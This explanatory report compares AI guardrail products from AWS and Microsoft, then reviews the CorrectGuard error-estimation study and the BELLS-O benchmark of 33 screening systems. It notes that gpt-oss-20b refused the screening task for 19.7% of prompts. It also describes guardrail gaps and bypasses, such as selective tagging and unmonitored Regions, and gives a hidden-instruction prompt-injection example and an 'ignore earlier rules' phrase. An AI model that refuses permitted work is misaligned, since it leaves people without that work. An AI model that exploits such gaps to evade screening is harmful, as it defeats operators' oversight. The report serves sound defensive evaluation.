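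Guardrails attached to a model call skip the model's reasoning content. If the bank's application displays or stores that reasoning, people may read unscreened text. ApplyGuardrail accepts any text, so a developer could use it to screen the reasoning separately.

The filters for harmful content can also run in detect mode, which, like Google's "inspect only" setting, reports violations without blocking them.

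AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states that guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". In the Standard tier, AWS has tuned the content filters for 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, and has only tested them in the other languages they support. Language support also differs between safeguards in the same guardrail. For Turkish, AWS supports the hate speech filter but not the detection of names and addresses. For Hausa and Zulu, it supports denied topics but not content filters. In the Classic tier, no content filter works for German or Chinese.

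The Standard tier also checks for harmful text inside code, such as in comments and variable names. AWS calls this tier's filters "more robust" than those in Classic but gives no figures. It advises customers to move less important applications first. Thresholds tuned on Classic need to be tested again on Standard.

### Enforcing a guardrail across accounts

Large companies often have hundreds of AWS accounts, and any team could choose a weak guardrail or forget to attach one. To prevent this, a company's central administrators can require a guardrail for model calls on Bedrock across the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. Developers don't have to name the required guardrail in their requests. The feature became generally available in April 2026, after a preview.

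A team can add its own guardrail but can't use it to loosen the central one. If a request falls under an organisation's guardrail, an account's guardrail and one named by the developer, Bedrock applies all three and uses the strictest setting where they overlap. The central guardrail also has a fixed version number, so the teams that use it can't edit it. Google's floor settings are weaker in this respect because a project can replace the floor it inherits with its own.

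A developer could still get around the rule by tagging one harmless sentence and leaving the rest unchecked. Administrators can therefore choose "Comprehensive", which ignores tags and checks everything, or "Selective", which relies on developers to tag the right text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* calls "Comprehensive" the safer default, but this setting may raise more false alarms on developers' instructions.

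The January 2026 version of AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) told administrators to ignore tags if they wanted to prevent this kind of bypass, but its sample policy honoured them, so anyone who copied the sample left the gap open.

Other gaps come from the scope of the rule:

- Administrators have to create the guardrail in every AWS Region where they want it to apply. A Region is a group of data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt or Sydney, and a team that uses a forgotten Region would escape the rule.
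- They can exclude particular models, so a reviewer needs to see the list of exclusions.
- Central enforcement does not support Automated Reasoning checks. In the January version, a guardrail that included them caused model calls to fail.
- The rule applies only to models on Bedrock.

Mistyping a guardrail identifier stops the safeguards from applying, but it also stops the accounts from using Bedrock's models. The mistake therefore causes an outage that people would notice, rather than a silent loss of screening.

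### The data perimeter

A company can also require a guardrail through its identity policies, the rules that define what each person or program may do. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that makes Bedrock reject a model call unless the request names the required guardrail. Someone who steals a program's credentials then can't use them to call a model without the guardrail, as long as the policy covers every kind of model call the program is allowed to make.

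The condition checks only which guardrail the request names, so an application could comply with the policy even if the developer has tagged little of the prompt and most of the text goes unchecked. To prevent that, the company needs central enforcement that ignores tags.

Customers can reach Bedrock through AWS PrivateLink, which gives the service a private address inside the customer's network, so prompts don't cross the public internet on their way to Bedrock. PrivateLink controls only the route to the service, and the guardrail may still run in a different country.

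### Where the checks run

Cross-Region inference sends guardrail checks to whichever of several Regions has capacity. The Standard tier requires it, so customers need it for everything that only Standard offers, including prompt leakage detection, checks on code and most of the supported languages. The Classic tier doesn't support it. Automated Reasoning checks also need it, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings > Cross-Region Guardrail Profile* by Turbot, a maker of cloud management software.

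The guardrail's settings stay in the Region where the customer created it, but prompts and responses may leave. AWS encrypts them in transit, keeps them on its own network and states that they remain within the geography where the data originated. How much comfort that gives depends on the customer's location, as the routes in AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference* show:

- From Frankfurt, a check may run in Frankfurt, Ireland, Paris or Stockholm, all inside the EU.
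- From Sydney, it may run in Australia, India, Japan, Singapore or South Korea.
- From Tel Aviv, it may run in Israel or in any of five Regions in the EU.
- From the United Arab Emirates, it may run there or in nine Regions between India and Australia.

A German bank's text stays under EU data protection law. An Australian bank that has promised to keep customers' data in Australia can't use the Standard tier on these routes. It could stay on Classic, which supports only three languages and is weaker at detecting attacks. Google's customers face a similar choice in regions where some filters are missing.

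Keeping the model call in one Region doesn't keep the guardrail's checks there, because the two have separate settings. A company that reviews data residency has to look at both.

### Checks that use the whole session

An ordinary guardrail check evaluates only the text the application sends it, so, like Model Armor, it can miss an attack spread over several messages. On November 29, 2026, Amazon announced a preview of session-aware checks, which it calls stateful guardrails. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), a machine-written summary of the announcement, describes two checks, both available through InvokeGuardrailChecks.

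For both checks, the application supplies the developer's instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation, and the service selects the parts relevant to the message under review. The first check looks for prompt attacks, including those that build up over several turns or arrive in tool results. The added context should also reduce false alarms. For example, telling a coding agent to ignore generated files is normal, but out of context it looks like an attempt to make the agent ignore its rules.

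The second check looks for security threats in users' prompts and in the calls an agent is about to make to its tools. It can flag connections to web domains or network addresses that AWS knows to be malicious, and commands that could expose passwords or give the agent more privileges. It can also flag a call that, given the session so far, breaks a security principle, although the announcement doesn't list the principles. The application can then stop the call, ask the user to confirm it, or log it and continue.

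Amazon published no accuracy figures for either check, such as detection or false-positive rates. Only approved customers can try them, and only in two US Regions. The checks also depend on the application to send the full conversation history. If it sends only the last few turns to save money, an attack that began earlier may look harmless again. Both checks are designed for attacks and security, not to notice a customer whose messages become more desperate over an hour.

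### Between agents and their tools

A check in an agent's code works only if the code calls it every time. AWS offers an alternative in AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) introduced Policy, which intercepts every tool call at AgentCore's gateway between an agent and its tools and decides whether to allow it. Staff can write the rules in ordinary language, and software converts them into Cedar, a formal policy language.

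A rule of this kind might let the bank's agent look up fees but not issue refunds. It limits the agent's actions but doesn't check the text for hidden instructions or private data. In June 2026 AWS added guardrails to Policy to check for these. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the guardrails can check what the agent sends to each tool, model or other agent behind the gateway, and what comes back from each action that the rules allow.

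Suppose the bank's agent fetches a web page with a hidden instruction to send the customer's address to a stranger. The guardrail could detect the instruction when the page comes back through the gateway, or the address when the agent tries to send it. Even if it detected neither, a rule against messaging outsiders would stop the agent. A successful injection can't make the agent skip these checks, because the gateway runs outside the agent. But the checks apply only to tools that the bank has connected through the gateway, so an agent with a direct internet connection could bypass them.

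Customers can also use another company's checks at the same point. The security firm Check Point made its own available there in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026) lists four, for prompt attacks, harmful content, personal data and unknown links. Check Point's categories of harmful content include self-harm and weapons, which don't have their own categories in Amazon's filters.

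If Check Point's service is unavailable or returns an error, AgentCore blocks the interaction, whereas Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft's content filter let traffic through in an outage. An expired access key would therefore stop the bank's agent from using any tool that depends on the check. Each check also sends the selected text to Check Point, which handles it under its own agreement with the customer. A bank that keeps its records inside a data perimeter would send some of them to an outside company for screening.

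## Microsoft's Azure content filters and abuse monitoring

Microsoft sells its screening in two forms. Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for running models and building agents, has built-in filters. Azure AI Content Safety is a standalone service that developers can call to check any text or image, including marketplace posts or game messages. Foundry's filters use that service's classifiers and block content themselves, but an application that calls the standalone service has to act on the results.

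Behind the filters, Microsoft also looks for patterns of abuse across each customer's requests, and its employees sometimes read the messages.

### Four categories and a severity scale

Microsoft defines four core categories of harm:

- Hate and fairness covers attacks on people or groups because of attributes such as race, religion or disability. It also includes harassment and bullying.
- Sexual covers anatomy, sexual acts, pornography and abuse, including the exploitation of children.
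- Violence covers physical acts meant to hurt or kill, as well as weapons, terrorism and stalking.
- Self-harm covers suicide and deliberate injury to one's own body, and also eating disorders.

Neither Google nor Amazon has a separate self-harm category. Microsoft doesn't allow customers to use the standalone service, including its sexual category, to detect illegal images of child exploitation.

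The classifiers rate content as safe, low, medium or high in each category. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*, the rating reflects how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, whereas Google's settings refer to how confident the classifier is. An Azure filter can therefore recognise a threat but rate it too low and let it through. For text, the standalone service also offers a finer scale from 0 to 7, on which each named level seems to cover two numbers.

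The customer's threshold is the lowest severity that the filter blocks. Microsoft's own examples for self-harm show the effect of moving it:

| Message | Severity | Threshold at Low | Threshold at Medium (default) | Threshold at High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remark about the warning signs of an eating disorder | Safe | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A grieving person asks for advice about thoughts of self-harm | Low | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
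| An insult that tells someone to kill themselves | Medium | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A message that glorifies suicide and urges it | High | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

At the default setting, the grieving person's message reaches the model, which can suggest where to find help. At Low, the application receives an error instead. Unless the developer has prepared a suitable reply, someone in distress sees a failure notice. The default setting can have the same effect on users who express wishes or fantasies about suicide, because Microsoft rates these as medium severity.

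Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which filter threshold is strictest. *Configure content filters* correctly calls Low the strictest, since it blocks content of low, medium and high severity. Two other Microsoft pages wrongly label Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". Microsoft's setup guide advises customers to start strict, with "higher severity thresholds", and then adjust downward. A team that followed this advice literally would start with the weakest protection.

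Microsoft has trained and tested the four harm classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. They may work less well in other languages. The severity definitions do not include detection rates, but the independent BELLS-O test has measured some by category.

### Attacks, copied text and agents' actions

Microsoft's Prompt Shields looks for jailbreaks in the user's message and for prompt injection in documents, such as emails and web pages. For the document check, developers have to put each document between special tags and rewrite some characters, such as accented letters and line breaks, as codes. If the bank's developers forget the tags, the filter has no marked document to check.

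In a chat, the harm filters check the latest user message but not the developer's instructions or earlier turns. Like Google's Model Armor, they can miss a danger that builds up over a conversation.

Protected-material detection looks for known text, such as song lyrics and news articles, and for code from public repositories. For code, it can return the source and its licence. Customers may have to keep the code check on to remain covered by Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend them against some copyright claims. The standalone version needs at least 110 characters of text, so it can't check a single copied line.

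Groundedness detection, which does much the same job as Amazon's contextual grounding check, is still in preview. The built-in version works only for streamed responses and isn't available for agents.

Customers who need a category that Microsoft doesn't offer can make their own in the standalone service. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* describes the standard method, in which the customer uploads examples and trains a classifier on them. A bank could do this for messages that pressure people into transferring money. The classifier works only in English and on up to 1,000 characters at a time. A faster method, meant for emerging harms, also covers images. Both methods are in preview. Foundry's list of built-in risks includes neither, so the bank would have to write its own code to block what they find.

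The task adherence check, also in preview, flags an agent's tool calls that don't match the user's request or come too early. For example, if a customer asks what a late fee is and the bank's agent prepares to refund it, the check should flag the refund even though it falls under no harm category.

Each check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. If an agent makes ten tool calls, with a check before and after each, the checks would add one to two seconds.

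### Defaults and permission to loosen them

The defaults for text models, as Microsoft listed them in December 2025, leave several of these checks off:

| Check | Default | What customers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | On for prompts and responses, at Medium | Anyone can move the threshold, but turning off blocking requires approval |
| Jailbreaks | On for prompts | Anyone can turn it off |
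| Attacks hidden in documents | Off | Anyone can turn it on |
| Protected text and code | On for responses | Anyone can turn it off |
| Groundedness (preview) | Off | Anyone can turn it on |
| Personal data (preview) | Off | Anyone can turn it on, for responses only |

Azure doesn't check the web pages an assistant reads for hidden instructions until someone turns that check on. Even with the personal data check on, a card number that a customer types would reach the model. For models that generate images, Microsoft adds default checks for profanity, public figures and deceptive pictures of political candidates.

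Oddly, any customer can turn off the jailbreak check, but turning off the hate filter requires approval. Customers also need approval to use "annotate only", a setting that reports harmful content without blocking it. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. In December 2025 the company said it wasn't taking on any new managed customers. A start-up outside these groups can't turn the four filters off, but it can set all of them to High without approval.

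Developers can also name a different saved filter in a single request, which overrides the one attached to the model. The bank's security team might therefore set a strict filter and find that one application uses a weaker one. Microsoft lets organisations set minimum controls for all model deployments in a subscription, the unit Azure uses to bill and manage a customer's resources. A reviewer should test whether those minimums still apply when a request names its own filter.

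The need for permission can cause trouble for legitimate users. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described software that writes clinical notes for psychologists and psychiatrists. The filter kept blocking routine phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", even after Müller's team had loosened the settings as far as it could and asked for an exception. Microsoft's own definitions rate self-harm terms in a medical context as safe, so these blocks appear to be errors. A Microsoft moderator replied that the system can't reliably distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent, and suggested that a clinician review each note before it goes to the model. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that moving a threshold won't fix a classifier that rates harmless text as severe.

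### Abuse monitoring

The filters check one exchange at a time. A single jailbreak attempt may be a test or idle curiosity, while hundreds from the same customer are better evidence of intent. Microsoft's abuse monitoring, as the company described it in July 2025, looks for such patterns.

The abuse monitoring system uses the classifiers' results to score a customer's traffic on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems deliberate. If the score or a single flag raises concern, Microsoft may select a sample of the prompts and responses for review. By default, another AI model reviews the sample. If that model's confidence is too low, or the model isn't available, an authorised employee may read the sample. Once Microsoft has confirmed abuse, it emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end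 access if the abuse is severe or continues.

This process doesn't stop the original message. Microsoft has explained that it also monitors the customer's Azure resource, not the individual person typing. If one user of the bank's assistant keeps asking for help with violence, the bank receives the warning and has to work out who that user was. Misuse of a stolen key would likewise be recorded against the key's owner. Microsoft has a separate feature that ranks potentially abusive users, but it depends on the customer sending a user identifier with each request.

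Microsoft promises not to store prompts for content filtering, but it can store them for abuse monitoring. According to its privacy terms, automated review stores nothing, while human review uses a separate data store in the customer's chosen geography. Employees can read only messages that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. They need a manager's approval, use secured workstations and look up requests individually. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

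Microsoft doesn't state in the terms how long it keeps the stored messages. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, another forum post, pointed out that an earlier version had said Microsoft stored all prompts and responses for up to 30 days. That sentence was still there in September 2024 but was gone by February 2025. Microsoft added the AI review to the same page in November 2024, which may explain the change. A customer who needs a firm deletion date should get one in writing.

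### Human review and confidentiality

Some customers were surprised to learn that Microsoft's staff might read their prompts. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024) reported a warning from Casey Flaherty, who had assumed that using Microsoft for AI was like using it for cloud storage, but concluded after reading the fine print that this was wrong.

The objection is strongest for customers who handle other people's confidential information. A law firm's client or a clinic's patient hasn't agreed to let a software company's employees read their file, and the firm or clinic may have no right to agree for them. Reviewing only flagged messages reduces how many people read, but it also selects some of the most private ones. Because the filters look for sex, violence and suicide, a patient's account of abuse is more likely to reach a reviewer than a question about opening hours.

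Microsoft's main argument for human review is that detection may be less accurate without it. Its automated review sometimes can't settle a complex case. It could mistake Müller's clinical notes for a stream of self-harm content, while a person would probably recognize them as medical records within a minute. Without that person, the clinic faces a greater risk of losing its service by mistake.

Customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends both human review and the storage that supports it. Eligibility is limited to the same groups that can apply to turn off the filters, and some advanced models have stricter criteria. Approved customers can confirm the change in their resource's settings, where the "ContentLogging" attribute is "false". AI models may still review messages as they pass through, so the exemption doesn't end monitoring. If this review detects signs of severe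 or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

This seems a reasonable compromise for a hospital or a law firm, although a small practice without a Microsoft account team may not qualify. The drawback is that the filter's mistakes can't be counted when nobody is allowed to read the messages.

### Estimating errors in messages nobody may read

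In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate a screen's errors under this restriction. They trained a second model, called a correctness model, that takes a text *x* and the screen's verdict *ŷ* (flag or pass) and estimates P(*y* = *ŷ* | *x*, *ŷ*), the probability that the verdict matches the true label *y*. The correctness model learns from public examples that people have already labelled, so no one has to read the private messages.

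The researchers used 13 public datasets with about 46,500 items in total. Eight contain harmful requests or attacks, four are mixed, and one, OpenOrca, contains only harmless prompts. To simulate unfamiliar traffic, they tested on each dataset in turn after training on the other 12.

The tests used three open-weight screening models (Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard) as stand-ins for Azure's filter, which was not tested. On average across the datasets, these models missed 46% to 59% of harmful items and flagged 6% to 10% of harmless ones.

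The researchers compared several kinds of correctness model. The most capable was GPT-5.4, which received ten labelled examples and the full text. They also fine-tuned smaller models on the text and trained a small network on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Much of a text can be reconstructed from its embedding, so they also tried a more private "fingerprint" of the text, which removes personal details, keeps only the sign of each number and adds random noise.

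The table gives the share of verdicts that each method judged correctly. The first row is the score for trusting the screen every time.

| Method | Granite Guardian | Qwen3Guard | GPT-OSS-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 58% | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, best of three variants | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Phi-4) | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| Network on embeddings | 73% | 71% | 70% |
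| Network on private fingerprints | 59% | 67% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than blind trust, but it has to read every message in full. A hospital that doesn't allow human readers might accept that. If it also rules out machine readers, it can use only the fingerprints, which helped slightly with two screens and made the third a little worse.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The best GPT-5.4 variant outperformed blind trust in Qwen3Guard's verdicts on only 6 of the 13 datasets. Of the verdicts it judged wrong, 57% were wrong, and it found 61% of the actual errors. An operator who can't read the traffic can't directly tell which dataset that traffic most resembles.

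Faulkner and colleagues advise against averaging the correctness scores over a month's traffic and reporting the result as the screen's accuracy. For the models that produced probabilities, which didn't include GPT-5.4, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct verdicts was at least 20 percentage points.

The scores are more useful for ranking. An operator can accept the verdicts with the highest scores and send the rest to a stronger automated check. Across all verdicts, 33% to 44% were wrong. With the best correctness model for each screen, the operator could accept 24% to 36% of verdicts while keeping errors among them to 10%. With fingerprints, the acceptable share at the same error rate fell to 14% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and below 2% for the other two screens. In every case, most of the traffic would need a second check.

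Those cut-offs came from labelled test data. On private traffic, the operator would be unable to confirm that the same cut-off still gave 10% errors.

The results may also not carry over to traffic with a much smaller share of attacks than the test data. If GPT-OSS-Safeguard kept its test error rates, about 49% misses and 6% false positives, on a million prompts of which 1,000 were harmful, it would miss 490 harmful prompts and raise almost 60,000 false alarms. Over 99% of its errors would then be false alarms, so a correctness model trained on the test data may have learned to detect the wrong kind of mistake. With Granite Guardian, two of the GPT-5.4 variants improved on blind trust in 11 of the 13 sets. One of the two exceptions was OpenOrca, which is probably the set closest to a bank's everyday traffic.

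Operators can also send their own test prompts, with known answers, through the live screen. This tests the real product without exposing anyone's messages, but it covers only the prompts that testers thought to write. A bank could add a sample of chats from customers who agree to let staff read them. This would help it estimate the false-positive rate, but the sample would contain very few harmful messages, and people who planned to misuse the assistant would be unlikely to volunteer.

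## BELLS-O: an independent test of 33 screening systems

Google, Amazon and Microsoft publish few figures on how much harmful content their screens miss, so customers have to rely on outside tests. The broadest so far, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), compared 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the researchers sells screening products. They worked with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris, with a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute.

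Some of the 33 systems are specialised classifiers trained to detect harmful content or attacks. The others are general models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which the researchers asked to judge whether a text was harmful. They tested 24 systems on prompts, 23 on responses, and 19 on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Microsoft's screening service is the only one from the three cloud companies with results.

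### Building the test set

The prompt set has 1,400 items, with 100 for each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless ones. The harm categories include hate speech, self-harm, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), and "integrity and quality", which covers plagiarism, cheating, fake credentials and spam.

For most categories, the researchers wrote 30 of the prompts, took 40 from public safety datasets and generated 30 with an uncensored model (one that rarely refuses). For ethical reasons, they wrote none of the prompts about harm to minors. Two researchers had to approve each prompt as clearly harmful or clearly harmless. They left out borderline cases, where a screen is most likely to make mistakes, so error rates on real traffic may well be higher.

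All 24 systems detected a larger share of the public prompts than of the new handwritten ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 81% of the public prompts and 52% of the handwritten ones. Some developers may have trained their systems on the public prompts, but those prompts may also be more blatant. The handwritten set also has no prompts about harm to minors, which most systems detect easily.

To test how well the systems screen responses, the researchers had the uncensored model answer the prompts, which gave 1,300 prompt-response pairs. They left out hate speech because most of those prompts are statements, and the model tended to agree with them. One researcher read all 300 harmless pairs but only 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The model had instructions to put harm above relevance, so its harmful answers are probably easier to recognise as harmful than those an ordinary model gives by mistake.

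### A suspicious early score

In the first round, a small general model from the French company Mistral had by far the highest detection rate, about 97%. The researchers had generated the synthetic prompts with an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and they suspected that the small model was responding to that model's writing style as well as to the harmful content.

The researchers therefore trained another model to rewrite the generated prompts in a more human style, using about 7,000 human-written texts paired with Mistral's paraphrases. Afterwards, the Mistral model's score fell three points to about 94%, while no other system's score changed much. That fall is equivalent to about 33 prompts, or 9% of the 380 rewritten prompts.

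The remaining advantage seems small. In the final data, most systems, including Mistral's models, did slightly better on the synthetic prompts than on the rest. The two Claude models had much larger gaps, of 12 and 20 percentage points. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, helped select the synthetic prompts, and Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that it favoured prompts that are easy for Claude models. The responses are all synthetic, so the researchers had no human-written ones to compare them with.

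### Results on prompts and responses

The table shows a selection of the results. Most are averages of five runs, which hardly differed from each other.

| System | Type | Prompts: detection | Prompts: false positives | Responses: detection | Responses: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% |
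| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Specialised | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Azure text analysis | Specialised | 52.9% | 1.7% | No result | No result |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

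Qwen3Guard, an open-weight classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best result on prompts. It sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the researchers counted "controversial" as harmful. If they had counted only "unsafe", it would have detected 82.3% of the harmful prompts. Other researchers have found that its detection rate also drops on unfamiliar prompts.

Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate of 0.0% means that it flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts. The true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, which would produce about 13 false alarms for every harmful prompt if only one prompt in a thousand were harmful. The test can identify a screen that raises far too many false alarms, but it can't show that a screen raises few enough for a busy product.

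Waibl and colleagues tested Lakera Guard, a commercial service, on its default policy. It flagged about 61 of the 300 harmless prompts, or about 20%. Its false-positive rate had been 16.0% in a run about six months earlier, and the researchers think the company probably updated the service in between.

Several general models detected far more harm in responses than in prompts. GPT-5.2 flagged 67% of the self-harm prompts but 95% of the self-harm responses. An answer with dangerous instructions is easier to judge than a short question whose purpose may be unclear. A customer who screens only prompts to save money would lose the chance to catch harm in the response. OpenAI's free omni-moderation service, however, did slightly worse on responses than on prompts.

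### Azure's score by category

Azure's 52.9% comes from a single run because of a quota limit, and Waibl and colleagues mark it as "indicative". The other systems gave nearly the same results on every run, so repeating Azure's run would probably not have changed the figure much. With 1,100 harmful prompts, the 95% interval is 50.0% to 55.8%.

The average hides very large differences between categories. In the table, the last column shows whether Microsoft's own four categories include something similar.

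| BELLS-O category | Azure | Qwen3Guard-8B | OpenAI omni-moderation | Match in Microsoft's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 93% | 100% | 68% | Yes |
| Hate speech | 90% | 85% | 76% | Yes |
| Self-harm | 90% | 91% | 87% | Yes |
| Physical harm | 74% | 98% | 95% | Yes, under violence |
| Harm to minors | 88% | 99% | 95% | In part, under sexual content |
| CBRN | 51% | 100% | 88% | In part, under violence |
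| Illegal activities | 29% | 98% | 84% | No |
| Harmful manipulation | 26% | 93% | 38% | No |
| Integrity and quality | 21% | 88% | 47% | No |
| Privacy | 13% | 93% | 46% | No |
| Cyber | 7% | 99% | 90% | No |

Each figure is based on about 100 prompts and could be off by up to about ten percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap between 90% and 7%.

The pattern suggests that Azure's low score has more to do with its scope than with the quality of its classifiers. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* limits the text analysis function to the company's four core categories, and a sample reply in Microsoft's developer instructions includes no other scores. The function therefore can't report a request for malware unless the request also sounds violent or hateful.

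Weak classification does not seem to be the main cause of Azure's low ranking. In the four categories that Microsoft offers, Azure detected 87% of the prompts, compared with 94% for Qwen3Guard and 82% for OpenAI's service. Azure would rank 14th out of 24 on those four categories alone, but it ranks 23rd on all 11.

Qwen3Guard caught 462 more of the 1,100 harmful prompts than Azure did. The five categories that Microsoft's list doesn't cover account for 375 of the difference, CBRN for 49 and harm to minors for 11. Only 27, or 6%, came from the four matching categories.

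Scope doesn't explain all of Azure's misses. Azure missed a quarter of the prompts about physical harm, although these fall under Microsoft's violence category. Only three of the other 23 systems did worse on these prompts. Many of the test prompts are short, calmly worded questions about how to hurt someone, and Azure may give a low severity rating to a question that contains no violent language. A different cut-off for the severity score that counts as a flag would also have changed both of Azure's rates.

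Azure caught half of the CBRN prompts, possibly because they mentioned weapons or killing. If so, the protection is weak, because a user could request the same dangerous knowledge by asking a chemistry question.

### Whether the comparison is fair

CeSIA faced a similar objection after it tested jailbreak detectors on ordinary harmful requests in an earlier version of the benchmark. CeSIA's *Frequently Asked Questions* defends this choice by arguing that a misuse filter in real use has to handle a wide range of threats. For BELLS-O, the researchers ran each specialised system only on the task it was mainly built for. They did not limit the harm categories in the same way, so Azure's text analysis still lost points for missing plagiarism and phishing.

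The 52.9% figure is a fair estimate of what a customer gets from this one function. A bank that turns on text analysis and assumes that it screens for "harmful content" would have almost no protection against requests for help with hacking. It would be unfair to judge Microsoft's classifiers by this figure, which also depends on the mix of categories. A test with more hate speech and less cybercrime would have given Azure a higher score without any change to the service.

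The individual rows are more useful to such a customer than the average. The bank probably cares more about fraud and stolen personal data than about eating disorders, so the most relevant figures are the 26% for manipulation, which includes scams and phishing, and the 13% for privacy. Adding Microsoft's Prompt Shields wouldn't close those gaps, because a plainly worded request for a phishing email is neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection. The bank could build custom categories, rely on the model to refuse, or add another company's screen.

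### Specialised classifiers and general models

In the predecessor to BELLS-O, Mariaccia et al. (2025) found that general models, when asked whether a request was harmful, outperformed commercial screening systems. They called this a "bitter lesson" because it suggested that companies would do better to use the most capable general model than to build specialized classifiers.

BELLS-O supports a weaker conclusion. On ordinary harmful content, the best specialised and general systems are about equally accurate. Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b on prompts was 1.4 points, which isn't statistically significant. The specialised classifiers also vary far more, from Qwen3Guard at 94.9% to ShieldGemma at 18.3%. (ShieldGemma is a small open-weight classifier from Google, and its score is not evidence about Model Armor.)

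General models' accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. Waibl and colleagues tried three versions on four models. The shortest asked only whether the prompt was harmful and requested a 1 or a 0 in reply. GPT-5.2 judged 94% of the prompts correctly with that version, compared with 86% for a longer one that described the task as content moderation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer wording, which raised its accuracy from 75% to 85%. They used the shortest version for every general model, to treat them alike, so their results understate what Claude can do. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum because more would have added time and cost.

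A general model may also fail to give a verdict. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, gave no usable answer for 19.7% of the prompts, mostly because it refused the task. The researchers left these cases out of the detection and false-positive rates, but an application would have to either block such prompts or let them through unscreened.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The jailbreak test used 19,049 prompts from four sets. The researchers built one set of 6,406 by disguising 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests in 13 ways. They built a second set of 9,069 with BET, a tool that combines several disguises. The other two sets were public collections.

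The disguised harmless requests resemble jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous, and the researchers labelled them harmless. A system that responds to the disguise rather than to what the user wants will flag them.

| System | Jailbreaks: detection | Jailbreaks: false positives | Injection: detection | Injection: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
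| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 66.2% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 53.2% | 2.0% |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |

Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, but it was only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a disguised harmful request as a disguised harmless one. For GPT-5.2 the ratio was 5.7. On everyday messages, Lakera Guard's rate was about 20%, not 81.9%. The 81.9% is also an average over three sets, and all 836 harmless prompts in one of them, BET, are disguised versions of a single sentence.

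Some companies may not mind false alarms of this kind. Few bank customers have an innocent reason to disguise a question about fees, so blocking everything that looks like a jailbreak would affect few legitimate customers. The same policy could block more legitimate requests to a writing assistant, because its users often ask for role-play and invented scenarios.

More capable models were not reliably better at catching jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 detected fewer than the older GPT-5.2, though its false-positive rate was also lower. The newer or larger model had the lower false-positive rate in five of the six pairs of related models compared.

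Every system did badly on at least part of the test. For the weakest attack class, the median detection rate was 11.6%.

The specialised detectors did best on prompt injection. PIGuard, an open-weight detector, caught 92.1% of the attacks with 0.3% false positives, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The comparison is partly unfair to the general models, because the researchers asked them whether a text was harmful, not whether it was an injection. An instruction to ignore earlier rules and write a poem is an injection, but a model could reasonably call it harmless.

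The two public datasets behind these averages support this. gpt-oss-120b detected 44.5% of injections in the dataset where many ask for something fairly innocent. It detected 93.9% in the other, compared with 99.0% for PIGuard. A question written for injections might narrow the gap.

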